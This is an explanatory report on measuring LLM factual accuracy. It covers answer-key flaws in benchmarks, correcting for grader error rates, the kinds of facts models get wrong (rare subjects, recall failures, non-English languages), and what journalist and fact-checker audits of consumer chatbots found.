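The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but removing duplicates hardly changed the score. Resolving conflicts between sources and accepting ranges raised it by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. Because these two changes partly offset each other, comparing only the first and last scores would make the corrections seem to have had almost no effect.

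Accepting ranges added 1.9 points without any change to the questions. For example, the key lists 8,282 UN Volunteers in 2019, and a model's answer of 8,333 was wrong under the original grading rules. The new rules allow an error of about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must be exact. These limits are partly a decision about how much precision matters. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the new key accepts an answer that is 100,000 too low.

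The new set also changed the order of some models. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 23.1 to 18.7, while o4-mini rose from 20.5 to 23.4 and overtook it. This may be due more to how the questions were selected than to corrected answers. Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, and probably also newer Claude models if they have similar knowledge gaps to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the only models whose scores fell by a statistically significant amount.

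Selecting hard questions can also concentrate errors in the answer key, because a question looks hard when its key is wrong and correct answers are marked as mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 970. If researchers keep only the questions the model seems to miss, they keep 388 good questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 7%. Many factuality benchmarks select questions this way, so it is especially important to check the key after selection.

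### How grader errors distort a 5% error rate

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the grader has the same error rates as the FACTS contradiction check, which flags 17.7% of correct answers and misses 21.7% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the grader flags 39 of them. It also flags 168 of the 950 correct answers. The measured error rate is 207 in 1,000, or about 21%, and four out of five flags are false alarms.

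If *e* is the true error rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, the measured rate *r* is

*r* = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.207 − 0.177) / 0.606, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates like the one above.

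The next table adds a better grader, GPT-5.4, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It recognized 61 of 70 real matches (a 12.9% miss rate) and wrongly reported a match for 3 of 94 other pairs (a 3.2% false-alarm rate). This task isn't fact-checking, but the rates show how a fairly good grader's errors would affect a score.

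| True error rate | Measured with the FACTS rates | Measured with the GPT-5.4 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 29.8% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 45.2% |

When errors are rare, most of the measured rate comes from false alarms. If a developer cuts a model's true error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the rate measured by the first grader falls by only 1.5 percentage points. When errors are common, misses outnumber false alarms and the measured rate is too low. Misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is *f*/(*f* + *m*), which is about 45% for the first grader and 20% for the second.

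### When the correction goes wrong

The correction depends on accurate estimates of *f* and *m*. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate is estimated from three mistakes in 94 pairs, and another sample of that size could have contained one mistake or six. If the measured error rate is 7.4%, one mistake would give a corrected rate of 7.3%, and six would give 1.2%. Correcting a low error rate therefore requires a large human-checked sample, made up mostly of correct answers, because false alarms are the main source of uncertainty.

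Comparisons between models are even riskier, because a grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with Youden's J, which equals 1 − *m* − *f* and is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On math questions, its J was about the same for both models.

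J is also the divisor in the correction, so a small J magnifies any mistake in *f* or *m*. In the biology test, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result that put the less accurate model ahead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

### The case for model graders

The 47 volunteers in the study by Aledhari and colleagues spent about 60 hours each, or roughly 2,800 hours in total, on 62 questions. A model can grade the same answers far faster and regrade them whenever someone corrects the key.

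Human labelers also make mistakes. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined 80 examples where its three best automatic metrics all disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. Some apparent grader errors in validation studies are therefore probably human errors, and the FACTS graders may be somewhat better than their scores suggest.

Model graders apply the same written instructions to every answer, although their verdicts can vary slightly between runs, as the Llama judge's did in the regrading of TruthfulQA answers. Their consistency also means that a biased model will repeat its bias across the whole test, whereas different people's mistakes may partly cancel out.

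Lee and colleagues show that a model grader with a correction can give a more precise estimate than people alone, because it can grade far more answers. Their formula lets an evaluator estimate when this happens. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen answers. The evaluator can calculate the error rate directly from those 200, or use them to correct a grader that has marked very many answers. The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

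| Method | True error rate 5% | True error rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human checks alone | ±3.0 | ±6.4 |
| Grader with the GPT-5.4 rates, corrected | ±3.1 | ±3.9 |
| Grader with the FACTS rates, corrected | ±8.8 | ±8.9 |

The better grader helps a lot when errors are common but not when they are rare. The evaluator would do better to ignore the worse grader and use the human checks alone. A newer method called PPI++ reduces this risk. It starts from the human result for each model and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the other answers, giving those verdicts less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable even when the grader was much better at grading one model than the other.

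## Which kinds of facts do models get wrong most often?

The clearest pattern, which researchers have found repeatedly since 2023, is that models get facts about rare subjects wrong more often. The best models have often stored these facts but fail to produce them. Models also have trouble with references, questions that join several facts, and languages other than English. Which kind of fact looks worst depends partly on whether the metric counts wrong answers or missing right ones.

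### Rare subjects

Models are less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Researchers found this with two sets of short questions, PopQA (2023) and Head-to-Tail (2024), and Min and colleagues found the same for biographies with FActScore. The usual explanation is that training data contains few documents about rare subjects. In its review of this work, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that support a fact.

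GPT-5 was also less accurate on rare subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh et al., 2026) extended FActScore's approach to 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. It sorted the subjects into three tiers by Wikipedia page views, with each tier accounting for a third of the views. The top tier for rivers contains 81 of the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, including the Yangtze. GPT-5's factual precision was 74–88% on popular subjects and 50–63% on rare ones.

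Part of that drop may come from the checking, because rare subjects tend to have short Wikipedia articles, which makes a checker less likely to find support for a true claim. Braslavski and colleagues collected extra pages that link to the rare subjects, which should reduce this problem. A model or its checker can also mix up subjects that share a name. For example, Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers.

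Search doesn't fully solve the problem of errors about rare subjects, because search tools can also do poorly on them. *With Argus Eyes* notes that dense retrievers, which match texts by learned similarity, handle common subjects much better than rare ones. On simple questions about named subjects, these retrievers do far worse than BM25, an older method that matches words.

### Never learned or not recalled?

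A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or can't recall it when asked. Calderon and colleagues used a test that distinguishes these two causes to compare facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
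| Recalled without reasoning, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, of those stored (derived) | 95.9% | 83.4% |
| Stored and recalled without reasoning, of all facts (derived) | 84.2% | 59.8% |

The last row shows a gap of about 24 points between popular and rare facts. The gap would have been about 3 points smaller if the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, and about 20 points smaller if it had recalled them as well as popular ones. Poor recall is therefore the main cause of the gap for this model and these facts.

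Smaller models store fewer facts. Gemma 3 1B, with one billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Models also recall facts less often when a question reverses the direction in which the original text stated them. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Researchers have called this the reversal curse and often explained it as a failure to learn the link in both directions. But on multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reverse questions, so they could recognize answers that they couldn't produce. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

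These results are based on Wikipedia, which probably appears many times in the models' training data, and much of the world's information is more obscure. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 rare facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67–93% of the facts in each language. Reasoning barely helped, and at least 98.8% of the reasoning text that models wrote about unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

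That test can't directly distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but can't recall. But in Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered far more stored facts than unstored ones, so its failure here suggests that these models never stored most of the facts. The two studies are compatible because one tested leading models on facts from Wikipedia and the other tested smaller models on rarer facts.

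A model's size also limits how many facts it can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. When asked about a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the person's field and one real piece of their work.

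Newer open models were barely better than older ones of the same size. Li estimated that they improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, or about 3 points over two years, which could be due to chance. If factual knowledge had become more compact as quickly as reasoning skill, the gain would have been about 31 points. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may have made the relationship between size and accuracy look neater than it is.

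### How close was the right answer?

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall failures by giving models the first token of the correct answer, which can be a whole word or just a letter, and letting them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The share was 40–50% for 13 of the 16 open models, including the two largest, and lower for the three weakest.

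The hint also reveals part of the answer, so some of the corrected answers may be lucky guesses. If the answer is a US president and the first token is "Abraham", the model needs to recall very little. Sok and colleagues tested for this by comparing correct first tokens with wrong ones that were equally likely and fitted the same type of answer. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, even when they would never have produced those tokens without the hint. For most of the errors that the hint corrected, the model could also reach the right answer by reasoning, which suggests that it had stored those facts.

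The correct answer tends to rank lower among a model's predictions when the fact is rarer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by two small models and recorded the rank of the correct answer's token among the possible next tokens. On TriviaQA, which covers more familiar facts, the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, it was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. The correct token was outside the top 100 for 19% of Qwen's errors and 35% of Mistral's.

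### Dates, numbers and names

Exact numbers should be harder than many other answers because a model can rarely infer them from something else. A surname may suggest a person's nationality, but it gives almost no clue to their date of birth. Li gives the example of an institution's founding year. If there are about 500 plausible years, picking the right one takes about nine bits of information, or the answers to nine yes-or-no questions. The model must have stored those bits because it can't derive them from general knowledge.

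This argument explains why a model might guess a country correctly and a year wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The answers in FACTS Parametric include people, places, dates and numbers. Cheng and colleagues report how common each type of answer is, but not how often models get each type wrong.

A comparison between kinds of facts would also depend on how much error the grader allows, as it did in SimpleQA Verified. FACTS Parametric, for example, accepts any answer from 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene. Similarly, a grader may have to decide whether to accept a misspelled name.

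### Questions that join several facts

The two-step questions in FACTS Search require a model to identify an obscure subject before it can answer. One example is when a European agency granted a special designation to a drug identified by its number in a database. The Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it. Cheng and colleagues don't report scores on the original one-step questions, so part of the difficulty may come from the obscure subjects rather than the extra step.

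The extra step may be especially hard because it often requires the model to get from a detail to a drug's name, while text about a drug usually gives the name first and then the details. If the model picks the wrong drug, it can give the correct date for that drug and still answer the question wrong.

### HALoGEN's nine tasks

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of different tasks, with 10,923 prompts and 14 models. The models are from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 era, so the numbers are out of date.

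The model should refuse three of the tasks: finding references for a false claim, describing a meeting between people who were never alive at the same time, and listing more items than exist. A program or another model checks each claim, package name or reference. The hallucination score is the average share of these that are wrong, counting only prompts the model answered.

| Task | GPT-4: answered | GPT-4: hallucination score | Llama 3 70B: answered | Llama 3 70B: hallucination score |
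|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 100% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| Importing code packages | 100% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Simplifying text | 100% | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| Biographies | 95% | 13% | 98% | 35% |
| Counting and listing items | 100% | 63% | 100% | 69% |
| Yes-or-no questions with reasons | 100% | 86% | 93% | 87% |
| References for false claims | 48% | 33% | 73% | 56% |
| Lists with too few real items | 39% | 65% | 55% | 74% |
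| Impossible meetings | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows how misleading the score can be. One prompt asks about a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 correctly refused virtually all such prompts, so its score of 100% is based on a handful of answers at most. This is GPT-4's best task on Ravichander and colleagues' utility score, which gives credit for correct refusals.

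The yes-or-no result is also less alarming than it looks. The task combines questions about prime numbers, where the answer is always yes, with questions about senators and flight routes, where it is always no, so a model can do well by favoring the right answer in each set. RedPajama 3B, a weak model that got 68% of its biographical claims wrong, had the lowest hallucination score on this task (39%).

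Invented references are a more serious problem, and models newer than GPT-4 still produce them. In HalluHard's research questions, 28% of GPT-5.2's references failed the check when the model couldn't search. The model must produce an exact title, but almost any combination of technical terms looks like one. The HALoGEN task makes invention more likely because there may be no real source for the claim.

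### Where HALoGEN's errors came from

Ravichander and colleagues also searched training text for the source of some errors, which they sorted into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data;
- Type B: the training data contained the wrong fact, or a true statement that the model took out of context;
- Type C: the training data contained neither, so the model filled the gap.

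Different tasks produced different types of error. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the researchers often found the correct one in the text they searched (Type A). Wrong package names often appeared in training text as the names of files in people's projects or of functions in other packages (Type B). For meetings that never happened, the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document, so the model had little to copy.

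The evidence about packages is fairly weak. The researchers found 21 of Llama 3 70B's 29 invented names, but they searched a public collection of web text rather than the model's training data, which Meta hasn't released. Some of the names also weren't mistakes. For example, a program that uses Microsoft's COM interface correctly imports "win32com", although the package index lists the package as "pywin32".

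### Questions about things that don't exist

Models differ widely in how often they treat invented subjects as real. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 or earlier about made-up animals, brands and other things. Mistral 7B accepted the false premise 86% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and Llama 3.1 405B 7%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because Llama 3.1 8B (13%) did better than the 70B version (24%).

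Newer models may handle questions about invented subjects better than questions about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for both and found that models struggled with the obscure real subjects. A plausible explanation is that a real but rare name is familiar enough to prompt an answer, even when the model can't recall the details. An invented name may trigger fewer associations, so the model can more easily decline to answer.

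### PRISM and recent events

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to isolate four kinds of failure with 9,448 test items:

- knowledge errors, where the model has learned something false or outdated;
- missing knowledge, where it never learned the answer;
- reasoning errors, where it has the facts but combines them badly;
- instruction errors, where it breaks a rule such as a word limit.

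The table shows the error rates of five of the 24 models.

| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning errors | Instruction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

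Every model had a higher error rate for knowledge errors than for missing knowledge. Many of the "missing knowledge" items concern fictional subjects, private information or later news, and test whether the model recognizes that it can't know the answer. The lower error rate therefore doesn't show that models rarely lack facts. Gemini 3 Pro may have done worse on these items than the much older Llama 3.3 70B because it seldom declines to answer, as was also the case on FACTS Parametric.

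Reasoning errors were the largest category for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the category includes mathematics, programming and summarizing, so most of it has little to do with recalling facts. The four sets also differ in difficulty, so comparing models on the same set is safer than comparing results across sets.

Recency is harder to measure than rarity. A question may concern an event that happened after the model's training, or a fact that has changed since the model learned it. In the second case, the gap in the model's knowledge is not obvious, because the model has an answer that used to be right. PRISM includes 275 items based on news reports and research abstracts from March to November 2025, but its main results combine them with items on other kinds of missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues also warn that some models may have trained on those texts. The risk is greater for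 models released since.

FACTS Parametric and the benchmark by Calderon and colleagues both exclude facts that are likely to change. In the original AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions needed information that first became public in 2025. A high score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will be right about current prices, officeholders or software versions.

### Professional fields

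AA-Omniscience covers six fields, and at its launch in November 2025 no model led in all of them. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

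These rankings don't show which field is hardest for models. Jackson and colleagues scale the scores separately within each field, so their chart can be used to compare models but not fields such as law and medicine. Even unscaled scores would depend on how obscure each field's questions were. The launch results are good evidence that a model can rank high overall and still be weak in one field, but all the leading models have changed since then. Repeating the comparison requires the full set of questions, because Jackson and colleagues consider the public sample too small for results by field.

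### Language

Sok and colleagues also tested their 16 models on MKQA, which has the same questions in several languages. The table shows accuracy without hints in five of the seven languages they used.

| Language | Average of 16 models | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28.4% | 18.8% | 52.4% |
| Spanish | 23.1% | 8.8% | 47.7% |
| Russian | 18.9% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| Chinese | 18.4% | 5.2% | 38.0% |
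| Arabic | 13.0% | 2.5% | 28.4% |

Whether the gap is smaller in larger models depends on how we measure it. The small Llama model was about 7.5 times as accurate in English as in Arabic, while the large one was less than twice as accurate. But the difference in accuracy grew from 16 percentage points in the small model to 24 in the large one. These are all open models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

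Models are usually trained on less Arabic text than English text, which probably explains part of the difference. The first-token hint raised every model's accuracy in every language, so some of the errors outside English are probably recall failures too. The hint helped less in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and reveals less than the start of an English word. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the models had stored fewer facts in those languages.

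Grading errors can also distort comparisons between languages. Braslavski and colleagues cite studies in which fact-checking was less reliable in languages with fewer resources, because the software was worse at splitting the text into claims and had fewer sources to check them against. A topic's popularity also varies by language. For natural disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese Wikipedia page views was only 0.16, so a disaster that is obscure in one language may be well known in the other.

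### The weak spot depends on the metric

Suppose a cautious model answers 100 questions about popular subjects and 100 about rare ones.

| | Popular subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 30 |
| Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Declined | 5 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 11% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 67% | 9% |

The model's accuracy is clearly lower on rare subjects than on popular ones. But it gives more wrong answers about popular subjects, and its hallucination rate on them is nearly eight times as high. A less cautious model that guessed whenever it was unsure would do worse on rare subjects by almost any measure.

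Models that lack the same knowledge can differ in whether they mostly invent answers or mostly decline to answer. Bang and colleagues asked models 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence. GPT-4o declined 4% of them and answered about 43% of all questions wrong. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and answered only about 12% wrong, but it also answered fewer correctly (32%, compared with 53% for GPT-4o).

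Longer answers show a similar split. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 subjects, which it sorted into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata has about each.

| Model | Recall: rare → popular | Precision: rare → popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24% → 39% | 76% → 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% → 36% | 51% → 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% → 8% | 51% → 54% |

For rare subjects, GPT-5.4 mostly left facts out, but the facts it did state were almost as accurate as those for popular subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 both left out more facts and got more wrong. Braslavski and colleagues, in contrast, found a large drop in precision for GPT-5. The two studies used different subjects and measures of popularity, so the newer model isn't necessarily the reason for the difference.

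### Why hard questions can't show everyday error rates

Cheng and colleagues built FACTS Parametric only from questions that five open models had all failed, and they favored questions on the least common topics. This selection makes the test useful for comparing strong models, but it also makes error rates far higher than they would be on a random sample of the original questions.

Suppose people ask 10,000 ordinary questions and a model gets 95% of them right. Five other models all get the same 400 questions wrong, and the first model gets 200 of those right. On a benchmark made up of only those 400 hard questions, its error rate would be 50%, ten times its 5% error rate in ordinary use.

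Using other companies' models as the filter doesn't remove this effect, because models tend to lack the same facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, 75–91% of the facts missing from at least one of two models were missing from both. If each model had lacked a random 80% of the facts, the figure would have been 67%. A question that five models get wrong is therefore likely to be hard for a sixth.

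The filter can also hide differences between kinds of facts. Suppose all five models fail the same 400 of 1,000 questions about dates, but only 100 of 1,000 about names. If a newer model misses half of the questions kept from each group, its benchmark error rate is 50% for both, even though the five models all failed four times as many questions about dates.

A test that lets the model choose what to say has the opposite bias. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles and checked a random sample. For subjects that Wikipedia also covers, 68.4% of the claims were true and 1.2% were false. The checkers could neither confirm nor refute the other 30.5%, so the share of false claims could be much higher. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of FACTS Parametric correctly. The model can leave anything it can't recall out of an article, but it needs to recall a particular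 fact to answer a benchmark question.

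## What do people find when they check everyday answers?

People who check the answers of consumer products usually ask questions much closer to everyday use than those in the hard benchmarks, but their results can still look alarming. The best-known figure comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which found that 45% of AI answers about the news had a significant problem, though not necessarily a false statement.

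The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. For this audit, 22 public media organizations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added opinions that its source didn't contain. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

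### Any problem, bad sourcing or wrong facts?

The table shows the share of answers with a significant problem.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 20% |

If 45% of the answers had a significant problem and 20% had a significant inaccuracy, then 25% had a significant problem but no significant inaccuracy. That is more than half of the answers counted in the headline figure of 45%.

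Gemini looks twice as bad as any other assistant on the combined rate, but the four are about equal on accuracy. The difference comes from sourcing. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, which counted as a significant sourcing problem even if everything in the answer was true. It also often credited a broadcaster in the text ("according to CBC News") while linking to a different source or to none. Without Gemini, the combined rate would have been about 34% and the sourcing rate about 18%.

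The audit's set-up may have contributed to this. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that this request changed the wording of Gemini's answers but not the sources it used. People rarely add such an instruction when they ask about the news, so Gemini's 72% may not apply to ordinary use.

Press coverage often conflated the rates. Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, gave 45% as the share of answers with accuracy issues and described the 20% as "completely unreliable". The article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gave all three rates correctly in its text, but its headline replaced "significant issue" with "error".

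A 2026 study by the company Forum AI has an even wider gap between the combined failure rate and the rate of factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The error rate is still high, but the 90% depends mostly on what Forum AI considers a biased answer or a poor source.

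### How the audit differs from a benchmark

The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* cites Perplexity's advertised factual accuracy of 93.9% alongside the audit's results. The two figures can both be right because they come from different tests. The 93.9% is the score of Perplexity's Deep Research mode on SimpleQA's short questions. The journalists tested the free default mode on questions whose answers could run to several paragraphs and depend on facts that could change overnight.

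The EBU and BBC started with popular searches and kept those that the most participating organizations had covered, without selecting for difficulty. The results still varied widely by question. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because there were only 30 questions, replacing a few could have moved the overall rate by several points, no matter how many people checked the answers.

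The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. Their answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had problems 47% of the time. In late May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Tests that leave out changeable facts, such as FACTS Parametric, can't measure this weakness.

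A journalist grading answers about a story they know can catch errors that a benchmark's answer key would miss. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after Peter Sullivan's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error materially unfair to the police.

But journalists disagree about what is significant, and these reviewers worked for organizations with a stake in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, was among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. The organizers hid the assistants' names and had each project team recheck every significant problem its reviewers reported. Rechecking should have removed some false alarms, but it wouldn't have caught errors that the reviewers missed.

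Results varied between organizations too. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant problems in 53% of the answers it reviewed and accuracy problems in 29%. The BBC's figures were 37% and 25%. Both asked their questions in English, so language can't explain the gap. It might come from differences between the reviewers or from the BBC's own extra questions, which are included in its figures.

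### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of its answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain the first drop but could explain the second. The improvement came despite a switch from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

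No one seems to have repeated the full study by the summer of 2026. When the EBU called for rules on AI-generated news that July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. The journalists tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash, so the 45% figure applies to old products.

In February 2026, Stanford researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting for six regions. The best chose the right option more than 90% of the time, but the same systems scored 11–13% lower when they had to write their own answers. The test measured whether the chatbots could find a single fact and didn't penalize missing links or poor context, so its scores don't contradict the broadcasters' earlier audit.

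Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the researchers' own summary, suggests one reason chatbots make errors in languages other than English. The chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. English-language sources may give different figures from local ones.

### When the right answer depends on the place or the day

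Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. Its first report on this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of answers from several leading models to 22 questions, which range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the answers by hand with benchmark answers they had written.

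They rated the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive topics. The most common weaknesses included presenting outdated figures and policies as current, and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations.

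An automatic checker can easily miss errors of this kind. If a chatbot gives a reader in Scotland a rule that applies only in England, a search will find an official page that supports it, and a claim-by-claim metric could mark it as correct even though it is the wrong advice for that reader.

The British consumer organization Which? found similar problems with advice about money and travel. In its tests, Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visiting countries in Europe's Schengen area, but that requirement comes with a visa UK residents don't need. Which?'s *Can you trust AI* ranks Perplexity first, ChatGPT second from last and Meta AI last.

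Full Fact also found that some answers changed from one day to the next. The inconsistency was clear in a few cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

In daily testing, unlike in repeatability scores on fixed questions, the correct answer can change during the test. If the government raises an allowance on Monday, a chatbot that gives Sunday's figure all week is consistent but wrong. A chatbot's answer can also change because of different search results, a product update or the model's random choice of words. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* therefore defines timeliness and consistency separately.

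Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is plenty to show how stable the answers are, but 22 questions are a small sample of what people in Britain might ask.

### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, deliberately asks chatbots about claims from its own database of provably false ones, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). For example, it asked whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a story from a Russian influence operation.

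NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. If every other reply debunked the claim, the share of replies that did so rose from 51% to 65%.

| Share of replies | August 2024 | August 2025 |
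|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (derived) | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim or gave no answer (derived) | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given (derived) | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated twice as many falsehoods as in 2024, but they also debunked more. NewsGuard's audit of seven languages, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), counted both false claims and non-responses as failures. By that definition, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If each debunking earns one point and each repeated falsehood loses one, the net score hardly changed, falling from 33 to 30. The 2024 chatbots therefore did slightly better if a repeated falsehood is as bad as a debunking is good, and their lead grows if a falsehood is considered worse than that.

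The scores for individual chatbots are less reliable. The Decoder gives Claude's failure rate in August 2025 as 10% and Gemini's as 16.67%. Those percentages would match three and five failures out of 30 prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots. This may be an improvement on the earlier 35%, but each round tests ten false claims then in the news, so some rounds may be harder than others.

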